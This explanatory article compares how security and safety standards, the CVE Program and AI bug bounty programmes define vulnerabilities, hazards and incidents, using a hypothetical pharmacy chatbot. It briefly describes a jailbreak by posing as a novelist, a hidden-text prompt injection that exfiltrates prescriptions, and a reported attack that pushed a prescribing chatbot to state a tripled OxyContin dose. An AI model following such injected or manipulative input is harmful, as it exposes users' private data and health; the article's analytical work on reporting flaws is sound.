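# How standards and laws define AI safety flaws and security flaws

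## What is an AI flaw, and who needs it defined?

An AI flaw is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that makes it possible to break a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects of the system's use. The policy may be written, like a company's usage rules, or it may simply be what users can reasonably expect. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" in this sense as its broadest term, which includes problems that nobody exploits on purpose and problems that have not hurt anyone yet. Standards bodies, regulators, AI developers and the programmes that catalogue software vulnerabilities often use narrower terms, and they disagree about what those terms cover.

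Much of the vocabulary for AI flaws comes from two older professions. Security engineers, who worry about attackers, speak of vulnerabilities, while safety engineers, who worry about accidents, speak of hazards. Longpre and colleagues describe both as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and distinguish them mainly by who tends to use the word. An AI system can easily have both kinds of problem.

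### A pharmacy chatbot with two problems

Suppose a pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The pharmacy has connected the model to its customer database so that people can ask about their prescriptions. A customer can get the chatbot to show another customer's prescription by wording a request cleverly, and the chatbot occasionally gives the wrong dose of a medicine in reply to an ordinary question.

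The leak begins with a weakness. MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, which accompanies a public list of common mistakes in software and hardware, defines a weakness as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. The pharmacy's programmers relied solely on an instruction telling the model to discuss only the current customer's records. The model receives that instruction as text, alongside whatever the customer types, and the database returns any record the model requests. Many other products could contain the same mistake.

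The vulnerability is the specific result of the mistake in this product, where this version of the chatbot gives out strangers' records in reply to a certain kind of request. MITRE uses the word only for a problem that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means the secrecy of information, its correctness, and people's access to it. The leak damages confidentiality. A weakness doesn't always lead to a vulnerability. If the database checked each customer's login before releasing a record, the same model could still be tricked, but it would have no strangers' records to give out.

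An incident is an event, such as a man using the pharmacy's chatbot to read his neighbour's prescription. The harm is what this does to the neighbour. Her employer, for example, might learn that she takes an antipsychotic and find a reason to dismiss her. Definitions differ on whether reading the prescription counts as an incident if nothing further happens. It would count under Longpre and colleagues' definition, which includes events that result in a policy violation. Under a definition that requires harm, the pharmacy could argue that nobody had been harmed, and the neighbour could answer that losing her privacy was the harm.

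The wrong dose involves no attacker. A customer asks how much of her blood thinner to take, and the model makes up a plausible number instead of looking one up. A safety engineer would call the model's tendency to do this a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. The incident occurs when she takes double the proper dose, and the harm occurs when she bleeds. If the pharmacist catches the error first, the event is still an incident under some definitions because it came close to causing harm, while under others there is only a hazard. MITRE's term "weakness" fits this case badly, since MITRE defines a weakness by its contribution to vulnerabilities, and it is doubtful that a wrong number nobody planted is a vulnerability.

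### Policies and the ways around them

Both problems count as flaws because each breaks a policy, though one policy is written and the other may be unwritten. The pharmacy's privacy notice promises to keep records from other customers. Perhaps no document promises that the chatbot will get doses right, but every customer assumes it will. Security specialists are used to unwritten policies. MITRE describes a security policy as generally implicit, reflected in the code or assumed by the programmer. *Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, also allows for an implicit policy. However, people can disagree about what an unwritten policy was.

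A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce output its developer's rules forbid. For example, a customer might get the pharmacy's chatbot to explain how to defeat the slow-release coating on a painkiller by posing as a novelist. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives several reasons for excluding jailbreaks from the company's reward programme. One is that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact on users hard to assess.

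In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. For example, a pharmacy's customer might upload a hospital discharge letter to its chatbot, not knowing that somebody has hidden a line in it, in white type on a white page, that tells the chatbot to send her list of prescriptions to an outside address. The model follows the line as if the pharmacy or the customer had written it. OpenAI (2026) describes the danger for agents, AI products that carry out tasks for a user, as attacker text that reliably hijacks the victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. For the attack to count as reliable and the report to qualify for OpenAI's programme, the behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time.

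The man who reads his neighbour's prescription does not fit neatly under either term. He persuades the chatbot to break its rules, as in a jailbreak, but he gets someone else's information, so Google's point about the user's own session does not apply to him. Because he may type much the same words as the would-be novelist, the technique alone is not enough to judge how serious the result is.

### Reporting a problem before publishing it

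Coordinated disclosure means reporting a problem privately to those who can fix it and publishing it after an agreed time. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* (CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure) describes the usual steps. A finder discovers the problem and reports it to the vendor, which checks the report, prioritizes it and prepares a fix. The parties then tell the public, and whoever runs the product installs the fix. The embargo, the agreed period of secrecy, is meant to keep attackers from gaining an advantage while the product is still vulnerable. If the finder and vendor disagree, they can bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

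Many people still say "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises against the phrase because vendors consider finders irresponsible if they publish before a patch exists, while finders consider vendors irresponsible if they take too long to release one.

The process can stall, as it did with a chatbot from the company Doctronic. In December 2025 Utah's Department of Commerce began a pilot in which patients with chronic conditions can renew certain medicines through Doctronic's AI system without a doctor's direct sign-off. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the security firm Mindgard fed Doctronic's public chatbot fake regulatory updates. The chatbot then listed the standard dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, as 30 milligrams every 12 hours, three times the typical dose for most adults. Mindgard told Axios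 that it contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January 2026 and got an automated message two days later saying that the issue was resolved. On 27 January Mindgard replied that the flaws remained and that it would go public. Two days later the ticket closed again.

Mindgard tested the public chatbot, not the version that Utah runs inside a regulatory sandbox. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, said that all the company's programmes exclude controlled substances such as OxyContin whatever a conversation contains, that the Utah programme applies strict eligibility rules, and that elsewhere a licensed physician reviews every prescription. So Mindgard showed that a user could corrupt what the chatbot produced within a session, but not that anyone could obtain a triple dose. In the terms of the pharmacy example, some would call this a vulnerability and others a hazard, but it was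 not an incident.

### Letting a problem in, and sorting it

A definition determines which problems can enter a reporting system. A taxonomy sorts those problems, for example by cause, type of attack or kind of harm. People often discuss the two together, but either can fail while the other works.

Google's programme shows that a type of flaw can have a label and still be ineligible for a reward. Longpre and colleagues found that Google distinguishes four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three for its vulnerability reward programme. The fourth is excluded because Google directs content violations to separate channels. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public reference numbers for vulnerabilities, allow an organisation to publish a vulnerability before classifying it. The organisation first determines that the vulnerability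 exists. It has a separate duty to state the type or cause, preferably with a label from MITRE's list of weaknesses, but if it cannot yet tell the cause, it may say so and publish the record anyway.

The two problems also need different remedies. If two databases both accept the report of the wrong dose, but one classifies it as physical injury and the other as false information, a table of equivalent categories would let a researcher combine their figures. The table would not help if one database had rejected the report. Longpre and colleagues found both problems in their survey of 12 reporting systems. A system's scope was often unclear even after they read its documentation carefully, and the taxonomies varied so much that information from one form does not translate easily into another.

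### What hangs on the definition

For a researcher, the definition determines where to send a report, and sometimes whether to send one. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, name a lack of clarity about what to report, when and to whom as a core hurdle, and say that many researchers end up not reporting the flaws they find. The survey by Longpre and colleagues gives an idea of the choice. These are some of the channels it covers that take reports about any company's AI system:

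| Channel | What it accepts | Required fields |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 |
| CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | 18–20 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems | All incidents | 15 |
| AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and all incidents | 7 |

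If someone notices the pharmacy's wrong dose before any customer acts on it, the problem is a hazard, and only AVID and the AI Incident Database, of these five, accept hazard reports. The researcher could also report the leak to CERT/CC, but CISA and MITRE ATLAS become options only after somebody has used the leak. The researcher therefore has to classify the problem before reporting it, and the recipient might classify it differently.

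A company decides separately whether to fix a problem and whether to pay the person who found it. SecurityWeek reports that Google's reward programme for AI covers attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval, while Google wants content problems reported through the feedback function inside each product. If Google had built the pharmacy's chatbot, the leak might earn its finder a reward, and the wrong dose would probably go to the feedback function. OpenAI has run separate security and safety programmes side by side since March 2026. The safety programme takes issues that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, but it excludes jailbreaks. It may pay for flaws outside its listed categories case by case, if the flaw opens a direct path to user harm and discrete steps would remedy it. The wrong dose easily meets the first condition but may well fail the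 second, because an engineer cannot quickly patch a general tendency to get numbers wrong.

A vulnerability programme has to decide whether to give a problem an identifying number. A CVE identifier lets a hospital, a software maker and a security team be sure they are talking about the same vulnerability, and a problem without one is easier to lose track of. Under the rules in force since 25 August 2026, the organisations that assign the numbers should not treat a condition as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. They must not base their decision solely on the product being AI. If they cannot reach a clear decision after an honest effort, the CVE Program tells them to err on the side of assigning a number. The pharmacy's leak has an obvious security impact, but somebody would have to argue that the wrong dose has one.

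A regulator needs to know whether a company must send it a report. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act as an example of governments beginning to require incident reports, which makes the boundary between a hazard and an incident a legal matter. A broad reading of "incident" can include cases where no injury has been reported. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry on Doctronic, *AI Prescription Refill Program Sparks Safety Concerns in Utah* (2026), cites doctors' concerns about possible side effects and drug interactions but no injured patient. The entry still classes the programme as an incident, on the grounds that the AI's use has led to harm "or significant risk of harm". An AI system generated that explanation, and the OECD states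 that the monitor does not represent its official views, so the entry is poor evidence of how the OECD itself defines the word. But a regulator who used this definition would expect a report from Doctronic now, while one who required actual injury would not expect a report until a patient was harmed.

### Two questions to keep apart

Disputes over these terms often confuse whether something is a flaw at all with whether it is a safety flaw or a security flaw. When a company tells a researcher "this is not a vulnerability", it may mean that it sees no problem, or that the problem is real but belongs to another team. A researcher who mistakes the second meaning for the first may give up instead of emailing the other team.

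The intake form that Longpre and colleagues built settles the question of scope in advance by including all flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents. The person filing the report then answers whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. These answers determine where the report goes.

Almost everyone would agree that the pharmacy's leak is a flaw, and most would assign it to the security team. OpenAI, however, places prompt injection that leaks a user's data in its safety programme, even though it involves an attacker. People are more likely to disagree about whether the wrong dose is a flaw at all, because it breaks a policy that nobody wrote down. Mindgard's tripled dose is harder to classify as a safety or security flaw. The danger to a patient would be the same as from an accidental error by the chatbot, but here someone caused the error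 on purpose.

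## How do existing standards define a vulnerability and a hazard?

Security standards mainly define a vulnerability either as anything that lets someone break a security policy or as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Safety standards start from the hazard. Four questions make these definitions easier to compare: what has the problem, what triggers it, which rule or property it breaks, and whether there has to be an attacker. The last question matters most for the pharmacy chatbot's wrong dose, because that case involves no attacker.

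### Definitions built on a security policy

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Besides coding mistakes, the causes can include configuration choices, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment. The definition doesn't mention an attacker. If the pharmacy's chatbot occasionally greeted a customer with the previous customer's prescription, that would break the privacy notice and count as a vulnerability, even though the customer had only opened the page.

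On the same page, CERT/CC describes a vulnerability more loosely as an undesirable, exploitable and probably unintended feature of software or hardware that lets an attacker do things that would otherwise be impossible. The accidental greeting does not fit this description well. Someone arguing about an AI flaw could quote either passage, but the formal definition should carry more weight because CERT/CC offers the looser one only as a way to think about a term that is hard to define precisely.

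CERT/CC's examples of impact range from access to someone's private data to physical damage and bodily injury. A vulnerability can therefore hurt people, but it is a security matter because of the kind of policy it violates. It is unclear whether the wrong dose counts as a vulnerability, because the customer's expectation of a correct dose is an implicit policy, but few people would call it a security policy. The broader term "flaw", as Longpre and colleagues use it, does not require the violated policy to be a security policy.

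An older version of the CERT/CC guide also defines an incident by policy, as a violation or attempted violation of a security policy. By that definition, a man who tries and fails to read his neighbour's prescription has caused an incident, even though he has harmed nobody.

ISO/IEC 29147, a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers how vendors should receive vulnerability reports and publish fixes. Its introduction describes a vulnerability in a system, product, component or service as "a behaviour or set of conditions" that "violates an implicit or explicit security policy". ISO (2018) published the current edition and confirmed it in May 2024. INCITS (2019), an American standards committee, adopted the standard unchanged.

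This is nearly CERT/CC's definition, except that the behaviour itself violates the policy instead of allowing a violation. The drafters probably didn't intend the difference, because their next sentence describes a vulnerability as a weakness or exposure that allows a security impact. On a strict reading, though, the difference could matter. The pharmacy's chatbot can release strangers' records, but until somebody asks for one, it has allowed a violation without committing any.

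ISO/IEC 29147 describes attackers exploiting vulnerabilities to compromise confidentiality, integrity, availability, "operation, or some other security property", but this description doesn't make an attacker necessary for a vulnerability to exist. The standard also traces many vulnerabilities to a failure to securely handle "untrusted or unexpected input", and unexpected input can come from an ordinary customer.

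Both wordings depend heavily on the implicit policy, which can change while the product stays the same. The CVE Program allows for this in its rules, with examples such as older encryption methods that faster computers have made insecure, and products that send data unencrypted, which people tolerated until attitudes changed. The program also recommends treating a default setting as a vulnerability if it produces surprising or poorly documented security behaviour. Surprise is an unreliable standard for chatbots because users differ so much in what they expect a chatbot to do.

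### Definitions built on an exploitable weakness

An older CVE definition is the clearest example of the other approach. It describes a vulnerability as a weakness in the "computational logic" of software or hardware components that, when exploited, harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* repeats this wording, as does *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

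"Computational logic" is an awkward fit for a language model. The definition's example is code, and the remedy typically involves coding changes, though it may involve changing or abandoning a specification. A model's behaviour depends largely on numbers that training sets rather than code that a programmer writes. These numbers could be called computational logic, because the computer uses them to calculate each reply, but an engineer cannot fix them by correcting a faulty line. The missing login check behind the pharmacy's leak is an ordinary coding mistake and so does not raise this problem, but the model's tendency to follow a clever request is harder to classify.

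The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns CVE identifiers for software in the Erlang family of programming languages, still presents the older wording as the official definition but adds four conditions. The problem must exist in a released product, an attacker must have a realistic way to trigger it, it must meaningfully affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it must violate the security model that the product is supposed to enforce. The last condition resembles CERT/CC's policy test, but here it narrows the definition because a problem must meet it as well as the others. For example, the foundation treats a function that crashes on invalid input as only a bug, unless someone can cause the crash from across a trust boundary, such as the line between the public internet and a private server.

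The CVE Program's glossary now defines a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that someone can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". It also includes CERT/CC's wording about conditions or behaviours and a security policy. "Product" has replaced "computational logic", so there is less reason to argue over whether a trained model counts as logic.

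The semicolon leaves it unclear whether a problem must satisfy both halves of the definition or just one, or whether the second half only restates the first. If either half is enough, a policy violation without an exploit would qualify. The rules' list of example security impacts ends with "another violation of security policy", which suggests that breaking a security policy can be enough, even where the damage is hard to describe as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. But the program covers only technical, cybersecurity vulnerabilities, so the policy still has to concern security. The organisations that assign identifiers also have considerable discretion, so the definition alone doesn't settle how the program treats AI products.

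The definition is also somewhat circular, since MITRE defines a weakness by its contribution to vulnerabilities. In practice, people get around this by consulting MITRE's list of weaknesses. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* gives three entries as examples, including writing data outside the memory set aside for it. All three are familiar programming mistakes that a security engineer recognises immediately. There is less agreement on what a typical mistake in a trained model looks like.

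NIST's definitions of a vulnerability are broader. CERT/CC quotes three of them, and its older guide credits a 2013 NIST glossary. The first covers weaknesses in a system, in its implementation, or in the procedures and controls around it, if a threat source could exploit them, and it adds the words "or triggered". The second omits "or triggered" but is otherwise the same. The third describes a weakness in a system, application or network that is "subject to exploitation or misuse".

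The words "or triggered" cover accidents, because triggering a weakness, unlike exploiting it, doesn't require knowing that it exists. FIPS 200, a federal security standard that NIST published in 2006, supports this reading. Its definition of a threat source includes a situation that may accidentally trigger a vulnerability. A customer who asks an ordinary question and gets an invented dose has arguably triggered a weakness in the implementation. None of the three wordings lists a property that the weakness must damage, which strengthens the case for including the wrong dose.

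However, the definition comes from a glossary of information security terms, and the people who use it are generally looking for threats to information systems. A security team could reasonably answer that the customer was under threat but the pharmacy's system was not. The NIST wording is good evidence that a security definition doesn't have to require an attacker, but weaker evidence that NIST meant to include every harmful mistake a computer makes.

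### The standard that stopped defining its terms

Until July 2026, the ISO standards on information security shared a dictionary, ISO/IEC 27000. Its 2018 edition defined a vulnerability as a weakness of an asset or control that one or more threats can exploit. *12 << 5555*, a post by IsecT, a company that runs a website about these standards, lists vulnerability among the 77 terms that edition defined.

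ISO (2026) replaced this edition with one that is "no longer a terminology document", according to its foreword. The new edition defines only the terms it needs for its own overview of information security management, 12 in all according to IsecT's *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published* (2026). It almost certainly does not define vulnerability, because a draft that SIST (2025), the Slovenian standards institute, published for comment contained 13 terms and no entry for vulnerability.

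The change affects standards that relied on ISO/IEC 27000 for their terms. ISO/IEC 29147 refers to it without specifying an edition, so the latest edition applies. A reader who follows the reference today will probably find no definition of vulnerability there, although ISO/IEC 29147 still describes the term in its own introduction. Anyone who cites "the ISO/IEC 27000 definition of vulnerability" should therefore say that it comes from the withdrawn 2018 edition.

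ISO/IEC 27005, which gives guidance on managing information security risks, contains the same undated reference but also its own definition. ISO (2022) defines a vulnerability as a "weakness of an asset or control" that something can exploit so that an event with a negative consequence occurs. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, including a policy or a device. The login check the pharmacy never built would have been a control. The negative consequence can be any outcome that damages an organisation's objectives, which is much wider than a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

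ISO uses "exploit" more loosely than most security engineers do, without necessarily implying an attacker. In ISO/IEC 27005, threats exploit vulnerabilities, and a threat is a potential cause of an information security incident. A note adds that a human source of risk can be intentional or unintentional. The draft from SIST lists human error, fire, flood and climate change as sources of threats, alongside espionage and sabotage. A flood can therefore exploit a vulnerability such as a server's location in a basement. A definition that includes "exploited" doesn't always exclude accidents; that depends on how the same body defines a threat.

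The draft also defines integrity as accuracy and completeness. On a literal reading, a chatbot that invents a dose damages integrity, because the dose is inaccurate information. Someone whose job is to stop people tampering with records would probably not count this as an integrity failure, because the false number was added to a conversation and the pharmacy's stored records are still correct. But the definition doesn't clearly exclude it.

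### Harm, hazard and tolerable risk

A safety engineer can avoid this argument, because a hazard need not involve information security. The 2014 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, which standards committees use when they write about safety, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This definition of a hazard covers the chatbot's tendency to invent doses.

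The leak is harder to classify as a hazard under Guide 51. When the neighbour's employer learns about her prescription and dismisses her, she loses her privacy and her job, but neither loss is an injury or damage to property in the ordinary sense. Unless her health suffers, she has suffered no harm as the guide defines it. The leak therefore fits the definition of a vulnerability easily and the definition of a hazard badly, the opposite of the wrong dose.

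Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, whether a dangerous event then happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. A pharmacist who checks each dose before the customer takes it lowers the risk without making the chatbot more reliable. ISO/IEC 27005 instead defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect may be positive. So a safety team and a security team may mean different things when they both rate the chatbot's risk as low.

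Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a product can have hazards and still be safe. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A kitchen knife is a hazard, but most people accept the risk because a blunt knife would be useless. The pharmacy could argue that its chatbot is safe if it makes fewer dosing errors than a human assistant. Its critics could reply that customers tolerate a tired assistant's errors more readily than a machine's, so the disagreement would be about values as well as error rates.

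The policy definitions of a vulnerability have no equivalent threshold. Under CERT/CC's wording, a condition that allows a violation of a security policy is a vulnerability even if an attack is unlikely. The vendor considers likelihood and severity later, when it decides how soon to fix the problem. A safety engineer who reports a hazard therefore commits to less than a security engineer who reports a vulnerability, because the safety engineer has yet to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

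Under Guide 51, designers should also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The pharmacy may have built its chatbot for adults asking about their own prescriptions, but it can easily predict that a parent will ask about a child's dose. Even if the page said "adults only", the designer would still be expected to plan for parents who break that rule without meaning any harm.

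### When a component fails

IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe, defines faults and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's ability to perform a required function. A failure occurs when the unit stops performing that function or operates in some way other than required. Suppose a chemical plant has a valve that should open when a sensor detects high pressure. Corrosion in the sensor is a fault. If the sensor then reads normal during a dangerous rise in pressure and the valve stays shut, the safety system has failed.

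ISO 26262 applies this approach to the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It defines "malfunctioning behaviour" as a failure, or behaviour that the designers did not intend. Its definition of hazard is narrower than Guide 51's because the potential source of harm must result from malfunctioning behaviour. For example, if a car brakes hard on an empty road, the braking is a hazard under ISO 26262 whether the cause is a failed memory chip or a programming mistake that affects every car of the model.

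Engineers can compare the car's behaviour with what its designers intended, much as they can compare a system's behaviour with a security policy. Either comparison is only as good as the intention or policy behind it. If the designers never considered a situation, their intentions are a poor guide to whether the car behaved correctly in it.

Neither standard requires an attacker for a problem to count. However, IEC 61508 recommends a separate analysis of security threats if the hazard analysis identifies malicious or unauthorised action as reasonably foreseeable. Such action can still lead to an explosion, but security specialists have to study how it could happen.

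### When everything works and the car is still unsafe

A car that relies on cameras can cause an accident without any component failing. ISO 21448 (2022) addresses this problem, which the car industry calls "safety of the intended functionality". Its central term is "functional insufficiency", which means that either the specification is inadequate or the technology cannot do everything the task requires. A "triggering condition" is a condition in a driving scenario that causes the insufficiency to produce hazardous behaviour.

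A car might have a motorway assistant that uses a camera to recognise the vehicle ahead and keep a safe distance. One evening, with the sun low, the car approaches a slow tanker whose polished steel back reflects the sky so well that the software classifies it as open road. The car doesn't brake and hits the tanker, even though the camera is clean, the computer has no fault, and the program runs exactly as the engineers wrote it.

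The functional insufficiency is the software's limited ability to recognise reflective vehicles. The polished tanker and the low sun together form the triggering condition, and the failure to brake is the hazardous behaviour. The harm is any injury to the people in the two vehicles. An investigator using only ISO 26262 might look for a malfunction and find none. If the engineers had forgotten to specify that the assistant must react to slow vehicles, the insufficiency would lie in the specification, and a better camera would not have helped.

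An engineer who applies ISO 21448 would look for such cases before the car goes on sale. She first lists the limits of the camera and the software, then the conditions that could expose them, such as glare, fog or an unusual load. She then estimates whether the resulting risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company might add radar, stop the assistant from operating in strong glare, or return control to the driver early enough for him to react. The team then retests the known scenarios and drives or simulates many others to find dangerous ones nobody thought of. The standard treats this search as a separate task because a list of known triggers is never complete.

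The analysis in ISO 21448 includes foreseeable misuse by drivers. A driver might switch the motorway assistant on in a city street, where cyclists cross in front of the car. The standard treats this direct misuse as a possible triggering condition. Another driver might read messages on the motorway because the assistant has worked perfectly for months. The standard calls this indirect misuse because his inattention removes the chance that he will brake in time but doesn't cause the software to miss the tanker. In both cases the manufacturer has to consider whether its design or advertising encourages the behaviour.

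ISO 21448 covers some misuse, but it excludes deliberate alteration of the system and leaves attacks on a vehicle's security to other standards, chiefly ISO/SAE 21434. If a prankster on a bridge blinds the camera with a strong lamp, the software may fail in much the same way as it does in low sun, and the engineers might choose the same remedy. But because the prankster acted deliberately, a company that divides its work by standard may send reports of the two failures to different teams.

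The wrong dose resembles the missed tanker. When the model invents a number, no component of the chatbot has failed, because the model's function is to produce plausible text. Its inability to distinguish a dose learned in training from an invented one is a functional insufficiency, and a question about an uncommon medicine could be the triggering condition. This is only an analogy, because ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles and the pharmacy has no duty under it. Still, engineers already have terms for a harmful AI error that involves neither a bug nor an attacker.

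### What the AI standards add

ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI published in 2022, mostly defines the qualities of a good system. For example, it defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances, and trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. The chatbot lacks robustness if it answers correctly about common medicines but invents doses for rare ones. But the definition sets no minimum level of performance, so a researcher cannot use it alone to decide which wrong answers are worth reporting.

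ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) connects AI with functional safety, the field of IEC 61508, and sorts AI technology by how well existing safety methods apply to it. Engineers can develop and review some AI components under current standards. Others need additional methods to show that they have the required properties, and for the most difficult ones no adequate set of methods is known. A small model with a few understandable rules might belong in the first group, while a large language model would be much harder to justify as safe. As a technical report, the document provides information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC began developing a technical specification to succeed it, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, whose parts were still drafts in 2025.

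Of the AI documents described here, ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to defining an AI hazard, but it applies only to vehicles. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue sooner than a full International Standard. The document builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by an AI component's inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors. In the tanker example, the software's failure to report a vehicle would be an inadequate output, which the engineers could trace to gaps in the training data, such as too few examples of polished tankers at sunset.

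The AI security standards focus on attacks. ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and digital technology, published baseline security requirements for AI as TS 104 223 in 2025 and then developed them into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The requirements cover an AI system from design to retirement and address threats such as poisoned training data and prompt injection. They also require developers and operators to maintain a process for disclosing vulnerabilities. A researcher who finds the pharmacy's leak could cite these requirements to argue that the company should have a place to report it, but they are less useful to someone reporting the wrong dose.

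ISO and IEC's own guidance on security threats to AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090, was also still a draft in 2025. Drafts can change before publication, so neither ISO/IEC 27090 nor ISO/IEC TS 22440 offers a settled definition. For now, people generally have to borrow a definition of an AI vulnerability from the general security standards. To define an AI hazard, they have to start from Guide 51 unless the AI is in a car.

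The table compares the definitions by element. "Open" means that the definition does not settle the point.

| Definition | What has the problem | What sets it off | What it breaks or harms | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC vulnerability, formal wording | Open | Open | Explicit or implicit security policy | No |
| CERT/CC vulnerability, looser wording | Software or hardware | An attacker's action | Limits on what the attacker can do | Yes |
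| ISO/IEC 29147 vulnerability | System, product, component or service | Open | Explicit or implicit security policy | No |
| ISO/IEC 27000:2018 vulnerability (withdrawn edition) | Asset or control | One or more threats | Open | No |
| ISO/IEC 27000:2026 | Almost certainly no definition | – | – | – |
| ISO/IEC 27005 vulnerability | Asset or control | Exploitation, in ISO's broad sense | Anything, if the consequence is negative | No |
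| NIST vulnerability, "exploited or triggered" | Information system, procedures, controls or implementation | A threat source, on purpose or by accident | Open | No |
| NIST vulnerability, "exploited" | Information system, procedures, controls or implementation | Exploitation by a threat source | Open | Open |
| NIST vulnerability, "exploitation or misuse" | System, application or network | Exploitation or misuse | Open | Open |
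| CVE Program vulnerability, current wording | Product | Exploitation; open in the policy half | Confidentiality, integrity or availability; security policy | Implied, except in the policy half |
| CVE vulnerability, older wording | Computational logic in software or hardware | Exploitation | Confidentiality, integrity or availability | Implied |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 hazard | Any potential source of harm | Open | Health, property or the environment | No |
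| IEC 61508 failure | Unit with a required function | A fault, for example | The required function | No |
| ISO 26262 hazard | Electrical or electronic system in a vehicle | Malfunctioning behaviour | People's health | No |
| ISO 21448 functional insufficiency | Specification or technical capability of a vehicle function | Triggering condition, including direct misuse | People's health, through hazardous behaviour | No; security attacks fall outside its scope |
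| ISO/PAS 8800 AI-related safety risk | AI component in a vehicle | Inadequate output, systematic error or random hardware error | Safe behaviour of the vehicle | No |

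## What separates a safety flaw from a security flaw?

People generally separate safety from security in one of three ways. Some use intent, assigning accidents to safety and attacks to security. Others use the direction of harm, calling it a safety problem when the system harms its surroundings and a security problem when the surroundings harm the system. A third group uses the kind of loss, treating injury or damage as a safety matter and a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as a security matter.

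Often it makes no difference which criterion they choose. If the pharmacy's chatbot invents a dose for an honest customer, most people would call it a safety problem on any of these grounds. If a thief breaks into the customer database and copies it, they would call that a security problem. Four other cases are less tidy:

- The chatbot greets a customer with the previous customer's prescription, although nobody tried to make it do so.
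- A bored teenager tells the chatbot to ignore its rules, just to see whether it will write a rude limerick about the pharmacy, and it does.
- A fraudster uses a translation program, which works exactly as its makers designed it, to write convincing letters to pensioners abroad.
- Someone paints a false lane marking on a road, and a self-driving car follows it into a wall and injures the passenger. The attacker steals no data and alters no software.

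Whether a problem needs bad intent to count as a flaw at all is a separate dispute.

### Accident or attack

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) treat intent as the fundamental difference between safety and security. They define AI safety to mean that a system avoids "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. AI security means that the system can withstand "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations" without losing confidentiality, integrity or availability. A security problem consists of an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit.

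To illustrate the difference, suppose Alice, a doctor, sends Bob, a pharmacist, a message giving a dose of 15 milligrams. Noise on the line might change a digit, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message by a public rule. If the rule is to add up the digits, she sends 15 with the checksum 6. If noise turns the 15 into 75, Bob adds 7 and 5, gets 12 instead of 6, and knows that something went wrong. Real checksums use better rules and catch far more errors, but work on the same principle.

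The CRC checksum doesn't stop Eve, who wants to poison the patient. She changes the dose from 15 to 75, calculates the new checksum, and sends Bob both numbers, which match. To stop her, Alice replaces the checksum with a message authentication code, which she calculates from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob know. Eve can still change the dose, but she can't produce the matching code without the key.

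The example makes a good case for finding out whether a system faces chance or an opponent, because a method that catches nearly every random error may not stop a single attacker. It is less helpful for classifying flaws. If Alice's software sent doses with no check at all, that one omission would expose the patient to both noise and Eve, so judged by intent it would be both a safety flaw and a security flaw. The authentication code would also fix both problems, since a random error makes the code fail to match just as a forgery does.

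Safety and security flaws are also harder to tell apart before an incident. After one, an investigator can ask what caused it and whether anyone meant it to happen. A flaw reported in advance has only possible causes. The researcher who finds it can say whether an attacker could use it, but attackers could very often use a flaw in a chatbot open to the public. Lin and colleagues accept that problems in each category can contribute to problems in the other. In their scheme, a predictable bias is a safety flaw, but a propagandist may be able to exploit it.

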